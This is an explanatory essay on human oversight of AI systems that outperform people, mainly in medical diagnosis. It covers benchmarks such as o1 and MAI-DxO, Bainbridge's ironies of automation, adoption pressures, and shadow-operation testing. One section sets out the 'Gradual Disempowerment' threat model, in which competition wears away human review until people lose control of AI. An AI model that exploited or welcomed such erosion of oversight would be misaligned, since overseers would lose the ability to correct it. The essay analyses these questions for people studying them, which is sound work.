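# Oversight and human review of AI systems deployed on tasks where they outperform people

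## What it means to oversee a system that does the task better than its overseer

Human oversight of an AI system covers the ways people monitor and correct it, and their ability to restrict or stop it. Oversight is fairly simple when people do the task better than the system, because they can use their greater skill to check its work. On a growing number of tasks the system now scores higher than people, but organisations still ask people to check it.

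A hospital might buy a diagnostic system largely because, in a test on past patients, it named the right illness more often than the hospital's own doctors did, and then require one of those doctors to sign off every result. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a similar case in which an imaginary tool called DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and the doctors 80%. When a doctor and DocBot disagree and one of them is right, it is more often DocBot, which raises the question of what the doctor's sign-off is for.

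Real results are similar, though less clear-cut. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) asked two senior physicians and o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024, for likely diagnoses in 79 emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing their source. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. At admission, the scores were 79.7%, 75.9% and 68.4%. The model's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients to three. According to Hoodline's *Boston's New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026), the version that *Science* published in April 2026 used 76 charts and had similar triage scores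 of about 67%, 55% and 50%.

### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other or with people. The results depend on the scoring rule as well as the tasks. Brodeur and colleagues also ran a preview version of the model on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases, and the first diagnosis on the list was right in 52%. These figures come from scoring the same answers under two different rules, so a hospital would want to know which one a vendor is quoting.

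Ground truth is the correct answer, or the best available substitute for it, used to score an output. For the journal's cases, it is the published diagnosis. Five cases about how to manage a patient have no answer that firm, so the graders used scoring keys that physician experts had written by consensus, and a high score on those cases means agreement with the experts.

An AI system outperforms people when it scores higher than a specified group on a specified task under specified conditions. In the Boston comparison, the group was two physicians and the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis. Smithsonian magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* notes that the model worked from written documentation alone. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions are often about whom to treat first, where to send the patient and what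 to do immediately, rather than about diagnostic accuracy. The researchers in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) also caution that a model can name the right illness and still make unnecessary suggestions.

Human review is the part of oversight in which a person examines a particular output, before or after it takes effect. The review is substantive if the person examines the output on its merits and could reject it. If the reviewer replaces the AI's output with a different decision, that is an override. People can be involved without having the power to reject an output. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how Ofqual applied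 the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor.

### Better on average, wrong where a person would be right

An average says nothing about which cases the system gets wrong. Suppose DocBot and a doctor separately diagnose the same 100 patients, with these results:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
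| DocBot right | 76 | 14 |
| DocBot wrong | 4 | 6 |

As before, DocBot is right 90 times and the doctor 80. But in four cases the doctor is right and DocBot is wrong, and those four errors could be obvious. For example, a nurse might have entered a weight in pounds into a field meant for kilograms, leading DocBot to give a slim patient a diagnosis that makes sense only for a very heavy one. Anyone who had seen the patient would reject it. A doctor who corrected only those four errors would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 90 to 94. This is difficult because in 14 other cases the doctor disagrees with DocBot and is wrong, and those disagreements may feel the same to the doctor.

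In the Boston study, o1 missed 27 of the 79 diagnoses at triage, and the better physician got 43 right. With those totals, the physician could have been right about all 27 of the cases o1 missed, or none of them. A hospital that knows only the two scores cannot tell whether its doctors could catch any of the model's errors.

Some errors are also worse than others. Brodeur and colleagues had physicians score how well the preview model wrote up its reasoning about simulated patients, and it earned a perfect mark on 78 of 80 write-ups, against 28 of 80 for senior physicians. They also measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones, the model listed from the triage information. Patients would probably care more about this second measure, but the model's median of 92% was not significantly higher than the physicians'.

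### Five purposes of review

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who want a person in the process rarely say what the person is there to do. They argue that without a stated role, nobody can judge whether adding the person has worked. They list nine possible roles, including slowing a process down and preserving jobs, and stress that several have nothing to do with accuracy. For a system that outperforms its reviewers, five purposes matter most.

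Catching errors is the purpose of oversight most people have in mind, and it does depend on the reviewer's accuracy. The reviewer can be less accurate than the system overall, but must be right in some of the cases where the system is wrong and able to tell those cases from the rest. Review helps when the system is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud with no human involvement, and a later audit found 93% of the accusations wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44% where a human reviewer took part. That is a large drop if the two groups of cases were alike, but almost any attentive clerk could improve on a program that was wrong nine times in ten, and DocBot makes far fewer errors for a reviewer to find.

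A reviewer may also know facts or apply values that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or in a clinic that has no blood. A physician who knows the patient can correct the estimate without being a better judge of surgical risk in general. Some of this advantage disappears once someone enters the missing fact in the record. However, how much weight the patient's refusal should carry is a question of values, which a higher diagnostic score does not settle.

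Conditions can also change after a system is tested. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, causing a fatal crash. The EDPS briefing attributes the failure to lighting and obstacles that were rare in the system's training data. In a hospital the change is usually slower. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the model performs. The officer can do this without being better than the tool at reading scans. If the share of scans that the tool flags doubles in the month after the hospital replaces its scanner, a person with a chart of past rates can see that something has happened. The officer needs that baseline and the authority to investigate.

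Review can also give affected people someone to appeal to. A patient who thinks a diagnosis is wrong can put the case to a doctor, add information missing from the record and ask for reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A doctor can listen and give reasons without being more accurate than the system, but one who decides appeals badly will turn some correct results into wrong ones. The doctor also needs the power to change the result. Without it, In-Mind warns, the doctor's presence may still give patients unfounded trust in the system.

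Finally, a signature identifies a person who must answer for the decision. On paper, this works just as well when the reviewer is worse than the system, but it may be unfair to the reviewer. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The crew had been using a new navigation system whose display showed, in very small type, which station was steering. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and later set aside almost $500 million to fit its destroyers with an altered version of that system over ten years. The captain was answerable, but had not known that running the system in manual mode removed some of its safeguards.

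Of the five purposes, only catching errors requires the reviewer to do the task better than the system, and only on some cases. The hospital's sign-off rule might serve all five or none, depending on what the doctor knows and can do.

### Before, during and after

Human reviewers can approve each action before it takes effect, supervise the system while it runs and step in when something looks wrong, or audit a set of results afterwards.

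In Utah, the company Doctronic is piloting AI to renew prescriptions for people who already have them. In the opening phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Later phases are due to replace this approval with checks after the fact, though accounts of the second phase differ. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company samples 10% of cases, while Healthesystems, a US pharmacy-benefits company, describes a retrospective review of every renewal decision for 1,000 patients.

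In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it declined to renew, they thought it was overly cautious 31% of the time. These agreement rates don't measure accuracy. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and a physician may agree because the renewal is sound or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion.

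Software developers have been moving from approving each step of an AI agent's work to supervising the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports data from Anthropic on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. The rise in automatic approval could also mean that users had stopped looking, but the rise in interruptions makes that less likely, at least for the users who interrupt.

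The timing of a review limits what it can achieve. The EDPS briefing treats oversight of the running system as the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output does harm. An audit comes too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong drug. But an audit is often better for noticing changed conditions, since a slow drift may only become visible over a month of cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which developers or safety staff watch results over many cases and may retrain the system.

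### Bainbridge's ironies

The problem is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge described it in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly monitors the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. If engineers can specify the decisions fully, a computer makes them faster than a person can and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check them in real time. The operator can only judge at a more general level whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, by what standard does the operator judge them?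 Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

Taking over is no easier, because an operator who has spent months watching a controller has not been controlling anything, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge points out that the company calls on the operator when something has already gone wrong, which is when the work demands more than ordinary skill. Automation leaves people with the monitoring and the emergencies but removes the daily practice that prepared them for both. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

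"Impossible" is probably too strong for the hospital. It applies to a monitor who can judge a decision only by making a better one, but a doctor can notice that a slim patient has a heavy patient's diagnosis without being a better diagnostician than DocBot. Bainbridge was also writing about processes that can fail within seconds, and granted that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers." A doctor with a chart and ten minutes is better placed than a plant operator in the middle of an alarm. The argument about practice applies more readily to the hospital, because a doctor who mostly signs off DocBot's diagnoses makes fewer of their own.

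Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or train on simulators, and that automatic systems fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. This last proposal would give up part of the advantage for which the company bought the machine. More than thirty years later, Strauch reviewed the paper and its influence in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017).

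Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them. Of her ironies, this is the most relevant to a system that keeps improving. If DocBot's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, its reviewers will have one error to find in every hundred results instead of ten.

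## Why organisations adopt a system once it beats people on a test

A hospital's reasons for buying DocBot affect how carefully it will check DocBot afterwards. If it buys the system to save doctors' time, every minute a doctor spends reviewing a diagnosis reduces the saving. Several pressures encourage organisations to buy such systems, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### A number for the board

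A board member can understand a score of 90% against 80% without knowing anything about diagnosis. The conditions of the test are harder to summarise. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that their diagnostic system got at least 80% of 304 difficult cases right, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the physicians were generalists who had to work without search engines or colleagues. In a later comparison, which Microsoft AI described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), physicians could use reference materials, and on very hard cases the system scored 83% and the physicians 36%. The system still did better, but a board that saw only the earlier result would think its doctors much worse than they are.

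The evidence that such scores lead organisations to buy AI systems is only indirect. According to the UK's statistics office, the ONS, the obstacles to adopting AI that firms report most often are difficulty finding a use for it, cost and a lack of expertise. A benchmark win on a task the organisation already does would remove the first obstacle. This explanation is plausible, but showing how often a test score decides a purchase would take a survey of buyers.

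### Cheaper decisions

The evidence on cost is more direct. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that the most common reason for adopting AI was to increase efficiency or productivity. *The AI skills gap uncovered*, a page from the IT services company Nasstar, puts the share of current and prospective adopters who gave this reason at 65%. The Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that close to 60% of firms using AI used it to improve their operations. Of those, 6% reported a smaller workforce as a result and 63% reported no change, so any savings at most of these firms did not come from cutting jobs.

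The advertised savings from using AI usually leave out the cost of checking its work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with experienced professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and people often repeat the claim that models do such tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper. Margondai and colleagues note that this figure includes only the cost of running the model, and omits the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the job.

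The omitted cost of review could be most of what the hospital pays. Suppose DocBot costs $1 per diagnosis, and a doctor spends ten minutes reviewing each one, which costs $30. Each reviewed diagnosis then costs $31. A finance director who approved the purchase because of the $1 price will probably consider cutting the $30 review when money is short.

### Keeping up with rivals

An organisation that adopts early may win customers, and its staff get more practice with the tools. The UK government makes the same argument for the country as a whole. In a 2026 policy response, it warned that if firms move slowly, faster competitors overseas may gain the benefits.

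Organisations also copy each other when they can't tell whether a system works. A hospital may buy one because a nearby hospital has, thinking that the managers there might know something it doesn't. Nasstar cites a Microsoft survey of 1,000 senior decision-makers in the UK, published in January 2026, in which nearly a quarter worried that competitors were adopting AI faster than they were. The same survey found 84% of organisations deploying AI for competitive advantage, up from 40% in 2025.

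Both companies gain from that worry, and official figures are much lower. The ONS found that about 35% of UK firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023, and only 10% of those users called their use extensive. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) gives 19.2%, triple the figure two years earlier. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. Part of the gap comes from the survey questions. The ONS notes that surveys of executives produce higher figures than surveys about direct use. A manager who has read only the 84% figure will still feel further behind than one who has read the 19% figure, and may buy more hastily.

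According to TechInformed, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Imitation would produce this pattern, but so would honest mistakes about a new technology.

### When not using the tool looks like a fault

If a doctor works without DocBot and misses a diagnosis that it would have made, the patient's family will ask why the doctor didn't use it. A doctor who makes an error by following DocBot can at least cite the 90% figure. Using DocBot may therefore be safer for the doctor, whether or not it helps a particular patient.

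Some employers have explicitly told staff that they expect them to use AI. In a March 2025 memo, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI well was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone". Performance reviews would include questions about AI use, and a team that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The memo gives advice on prompting but none on checking the output.

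Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding assistants, and called those who had not done so to a Saturday meeting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*, reports that he fired some who had no good reason for not using them. By then AI wrote about a third of the company's code, and Armstrong wanted it to write half by the end of the quarter. When Coinbase cut 14% of its staff in May 2026, he argued for fewer levels of management because "layers slow things down" (Fortune, 2026). He was talking about managers, not code review, but his argument also applies to managers who have to approve work.

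Pressure can also come from colleagues. An Amazon employee told Big Technology that anyone who wrote documents without AI while teammates used it would end up in the company's performance-management system "for failing to keep up". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has treated an engineer's use of tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) as a key measure. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

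### Amazon's second thoughts

Targets like these are easy to game. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in 2026 some Amazon employees set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb an internal leaderboard called Kirorank, which the company then scrapped. "Tokenmaxxing" is the industry's word for increasing token use for its own sake.

In Amazon's new guidance for its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, published on October 27, 2026, Terkowitz (2026) wrote that the company should judge engineers by long-term outcomes. Terkowitz called token counts and adoption rates "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. Under the guidance, engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should document why and tell a manager, which Terkowitz described as "a finding, not a failing".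 This removes some of the stigma of not using the tools, although engineers still have to explain why they don't use them.

The same guidance still urges engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible or risk falling behind. Terkowitz also argued that the flawed measures correlate well with useful output, and advised managers to look at both the lightest and heaviest users to see whether the heavy users are delivering more. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, adds that Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Terkowitz lists the number of code reviews among the flawed measures. This is the part of the guidance most relevant to oversight, because a count of completed reviews includes silent approvals as well as substantive reviews.

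Shopify has run into a related problem. By September 2026 its CEO, Lütke, was complaining about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code so poor that colleagues had to spend extra time on them. *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes workers who produce more while their colleagues do more fixing. A measure of each worker's output would include the extra production but not the extra time their colleagues spent.

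### The competitive argument

The pressures so far explain why an organisation buys a system. A more general argument suggests that competition will also wear away the review. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, without any sudden AI takeover. One of the causes is that companies which keep strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage against companies willing to hand control to AI, and might become uncompetitive. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

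1. Review costs a firm time or money on each decision.
2. The benefits of review are harder to see than the costs.
3. Customers and investors reward what they can see, so firms that review less gain ground.
4. Regulation and other outside forces do not make up the difference.
5. Firms that still review must therefore cut back or shrink.

Kulveit and colleagues do not say explicitly that customers cannot see whether review is worth its price, but their argument depends on something like that claim. If customers could see that it was, they would pay for it, and the careful firm would not be at a competitive disadvantage.

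Review takes time, and that time matters more as systems get faster. Suppose a doctor takes 30 minutes to make a diagnosis unaided and 10 minutes to check one of DocBot's. A hospital that reviews every diagnosis can still handle three times as many patients as before. But review takes up almost all the remaining time, so a rival that skips it could be many times faster still.

But a firm can gain a lot while still checking the system's output. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to its model Claude. They described checking its output, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences. Yet after the engineering teams adopted Claude Code, merged code changes per engineer per day rose by 67%. Anthropic sells the tool, merged changes are a rough measure of value,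 and the models have improved a great deal since. The argument depends on how much faster the same engineers would have been without checking, which the figures don't measure.

Many of the errors that reviewers prevent are hard to see, because a mistake caught in time has no consequences to put in an annual report. Terkowitz concedes that long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. But the gains from AI can be just as hard to see. In the UK government's survey, carried out by Technopolis Group, 75% of firms using AI reported higher productivity, but 77% had not yet seen a measurable rise in revenue. With most adopters yet to see higher revenue, it is too early to conclude that the market is rewarding the firms that check AI's work least.

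How much business a careless firm gains also depends on the market. A software company can lose customers to a faster rival within months, but emergency patients mostly go to the nearest hospital, and a public agency may have no rival. None of these surveys shows careful firms losing business to careless ones, though they were not designed to detect this.

### Where checking pays

The weakest premise is that nothing outside the firm offsets the advantage of skipping human review. In the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, a company that skipped the required review would not have been allowed to operate. Kulveit and colleagues might answer that Utah already plans to loosen that rule. Commercial pressure could be eroding the rule, or the regulator could be relaxing a costly requirement as evidence comes in, depending on whether the evidence is good.

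Regulation also worries firms that have not yet adopted AI. In the Canadian survey, 17.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance named regulatory concerns as a barrier to using AI, and 26.4% named cybersecurity or privacy. Both figures were higher in information and cultural industries, even though that sector used AI more than any other. Such concerns may affect how firms adopt AI more than whether they adopt it.

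Liability gives organisations more reason to check an AI system's output when errors are expensive. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800. That sum would not pay for many hours of human review. A hospital that could face a claim over a missed cancer has far more reason to check.

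Professional norms and customers can have the same effect. The Anthropic engineers kept checking high-stakes code because of the standards they held it to, even though their company had good reason to promote delegation. Technopolis found that UK businesses, the customers for these systems, see a need for human oversight where errors could cause harm. Even AI companies have delayed models over safety concerns, despite working in a fast-moving market.

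Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In that scenario, every feedback makes the problem worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to notice, organise and resist, so that trends stall or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do anticipate resistance, but think companies that profit from AI will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The two sides therefore disagree about whether opposition can form before would-be opponents of AI lose their economic leverage. Amazon's change of course is a small example of correction, but it came from inside the company and was partly about computing costs, so it is weak evidence on whether firms will correct a harm that falls on someone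 else.

The competitive argument for adopting a system is strongest where gains in speed are easy to see, errors take time to appear, the people harmed are not the customers, and the work requires no licence. It is much weaker for prescribing drugs.

### What delay costs

Apart from any pressure on them, organisations have a good reason to adopt quickly if the system really is better, because waiting does harm. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month. Its doctors diagnose 800 of them correctly and DocBot would diagnose 900. If the hospital spends three months on a trial while the doctors carry on as before, 300 more patients get a wrong diagnosis than if it had adopted DocBot immediately. Those patients will never know that the delay affected them, so nobody is likely to complain about it.

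Now suppose DocBot has a fault that makes it misread a field in this hospital's records. A doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients, but this fault affects every case DocBot handles until someone finds it. It cuts the number of correct diagnoses from 900 a month to 600, which leaves patients worse off than they were with the doctors alone.

Suppose the trial would reveal the fault and allow the hospital to fix it. Let *p* be the chance that DocBot has such a fault, and *L* the number of months it would go unnoticed without a trial. The hospital loses 300 × *p* × *L* correct diagnoses on average if it adopts DocBot at once, and 300 if it runs the trial first. The trial is worth running when *p* × *L* is greater than 1.

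| Months before anyone notices the fault | The trial is worth it if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (never worth it) |
| 3 | 33% |
| 6 | 17% |
| 12 | 8% |

A hospital that would spot the fault within a month should therefore adopt the system immediately, at least if it counts every wrong diagnosis equally. If it would take a year to spot the fault, it should run the trial first, even if it thinks a fault is fairly unlikely. Good monitoring after adoption makes fast adoption safer, so people who want speed have a reason to fund oversight. If the trial would catch only half of such faults, a fault must be twice as likely to justify running it.

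The calculation gives the same result if fifty hospitals buy DocBot, because the possible gain and the possible loss both grow fifty-fold. But if they all switch in the same month, none is left as a comparison, and a fault in the product may take longer to find.

The result also depends on whether DocBot keeps its ten-point lead with this hospital's patients and records. If the lead were four points, about what o1 had at admission in the Boston study, a three-month delay would mean 120 fewer correct diagnoses instead of 300 fewer. At that lead, if the same fault would go unnoticed for a year, the trial is worth running when the chance of a fault is above about 3%.

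## Testing whether the result holds where the system will be used

A hospital can start checking a benchmark result by reading how the developers ran the test. If the result survives, the hospital can run the system on its own patients without letting it affect their care, then let some of its doctors use it. Reading alone can answer many questions, as it does for Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, the subject of a paper in *Science* in October 2026.

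MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an ordinary language model play a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests that would add little. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version on simulations of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each simulation, a physician or an AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and gives out only the facts requested. A third grades the diagnosis from one to five, and a four or five counts as correct.

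The *Science* version scored 83% on the hard cases, against 36% for physicians. Microsoft also tested it on more typical emergency cases, where it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

### The people in the comparison

Nori and colleagues did not let the 21 physicians in the 2025 test use search engines, because the journal's cases and their answers are online. Seventeen of the physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to finish as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent about 12 minutes on each. The best physician scored 41%, twice the average.

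In the *Science* version, physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases, EconoTimes reports. The 36% figure for physicians with references is a better comparison for a hospital, where doctors can look things up. Neither figure includes specialists, to whom a generalist would normally refer such unusual cases. The result is therefore more relevant to a rural clinic with one generalist than to a city hospital with specialists in every department.

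The hospital should also ask what it would use if it did not buy the system. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that the language model GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases by itself and 83.2% inside MAI-DxO. If the hospital's doctors already have a model like GPT-5, the purchase would add about four percentage points of accuracy, not 47.

Some human baselines come from too few people to be useful. In *AgentClinic*, another simulated benchmark, three physicians averaged 54%, give or take 28.5 points. The best model scored 62%, which is no evidence that it beats doctors in general. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, ten physicians, from a new resident to a specialist with 15 years' experience, worked under the same conditions as the AI. The shared conditions make the comparison fair, but a doctor at work can also examine the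 patient and phone a colleague.

### The mix of cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* picks its cases because they are hard and instructive. None of the patients in the 2025 test was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives, where a system finds an illness that isn't there. In an emergency department, these could be most of the system's errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a serious illness, and DocBot flags 45 of them but also flags 10% of the other 950. Of its 140 alarms, 95 would be false. None of those false alarms would appear in a test that included only the 50 seriously ill patients.

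MAI-DxO's lead fell from 47 points to 33 on the emergency cases, which are a better guide to ordinary work. Those cases came from the MIMIC-IV-ED dataset, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The dataset's records all come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The same lead may not hold at a hospital where the patients are different or doctors write their notes differently.

The simulation also differs from a real consultation. When a physician or system ordered a test that the original case did not mention, the model holding the file made up a plausible result. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies objected to only eight, so the replies were probably realistic enough. But the replies were in tidy clinical language, whereas real patients forget things and contradict themselves. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model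 Conversations*, point out that the simulator's replies and the limits of the test partly determine when a model stops asking questions. An overall score cannot separate these influences from the model's skill.

### Answers in the training data

If a case and its answer were in a model's training data, the model may be recalling the diagnosis instead of working it out. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. This is good evidence that memorization does not explain the 2025 result.

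This protection is temporary, however, because a case published in 2025 is new to a model trained in 2024 but may be in the training data of one trained in 2026. Each new model therefore needs new cases. The simplest source is the hospital's own recent records, provided the vendor has not trained on them. Someone must also remove anything added to each record after the point when DocBot would see it. If a triage chart includes a drug that a doctor prescribed after making the diagnosis, DocBot can infer the diagnosis from the drug.

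### What the average hides

To diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, pathologists count plasma cells in a bone marrow sample. These may be only 1% to 15% of the cells (Gitau, 2026, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*). If they are 5%, a program that identifies none of them still classifies 95% of the cells correctly. Gitau adds that a program can also do well on typical plasma cells but fail on the abnormal forms most common in aggressive disease, and its average score would not reveal that failure. Reporting results separately for each group that matters would reveal both problems.

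MAI-DxO's 83% score doesn't distinguish between very different kinds of errors, because it counts both threes and ones on the grading scale as wrong. A three means the diagnosis is in the right general category of disease but contains a major mistake, while a one means that following the diagnosis would probably harm the patient. A hospital should ask the vendor how many of the wrong answers were ones, and compare that number with the physicians'.

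### The outcome the hospital wants

The MAI-DxO test measured whether the system named the right illness and how much the tests it ordered would have cost. EconoTimes notes that it did not measure treatment quality or patient outcomes. The right diagnosis helps only if it comes in time and changes what the doctor does. A doctor who uses DocBot for a second opinion may care more about its list of possible illnesses than about its final answer. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing such lists.

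If the hospital wants to save money, it needs to know which version of the system produced the savings. 凤凰网 gives an average cost of $5,430 a case for the version that scored 83.2%, more than the $4,725 for physicians with references. A version with a budget scored 80.9% at $2,241. A sales presentation could combine the higher score with the lower cost, though no single version achieved both.

After these checks, the MAI-DxO result still shows that the system found the diagnosis much more often than a generalist working alone, both on difficult published cases and on emergency records from one hospital. That is a good reason for a hospital to try the system on live cases. The result does not show that the system beats the hospital's specialists, that it raises few false alarms, or that patients do better when their doctors use it.

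### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system runs alongside existing practice without affecting it. DocBot would receive each new patient's record at the same time as the doctor and store a diagnosis that the doctor can't see. Weeks later, when more is known about the patient, independent physicians would compare the two diagnoses.

This tests DocBot on the hospital's real patients, with the gaps and typing errors in their records. It also shows how often the doctor is right when DocBot is wrong. If DocBot's earlier figures hold, a month of 1,000 patients would produce about 140 cases in which only DocBot was right and 40 in which only the doctor was. DocBot's lead would then be 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points, so one month is enough to confirm a large lead.

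The hardest part is finding out who was right. Suppose DocBot diagnoses a blood clot in the lung and the doctor diagnoses a pulled muscle. The doctor doesn't order a scan, the patient goes home, and the record shows a pulled muscle. If the graders rely on the record, they will mark DocBot wrong even if the patient had a clot. They should follow up disagreements by calling patients and checking for later admissions. They should also examine a random sample of agreements, because the doctor and DocBot can make the same mistake.

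The hospital must also decide in advance what to do if DocBot's hidden diagnosis is an emergency that the doctor has missed. For example, a second doctor could see urgent alerts and step in. This would change the care of those patients, so the graders should compare the diagnoses made before the second doctor stepped in.

Microsoft's next study at Beth Israel Deaconess will resemble shadow operation. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) adds that the study will test triage in emergency waiting rooms. A study of Google's AMIE at the same hospital was closer to a supervised trial because AMIE could influence care. 凤凰网 reports that 98 patients described their symptoms to AMIE before a clinic visit while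 a doctor supervised, and the treating doctor could read the conversation first.

### Three hundred clean cases

Suppose the graders review *n* cases and find none in which DocBot made a particular severe error, such as sending home a patient with a heart attack. If the error has a chance *p* of occurring in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

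| Cases without the error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 1,000 patients a month |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2½ years |

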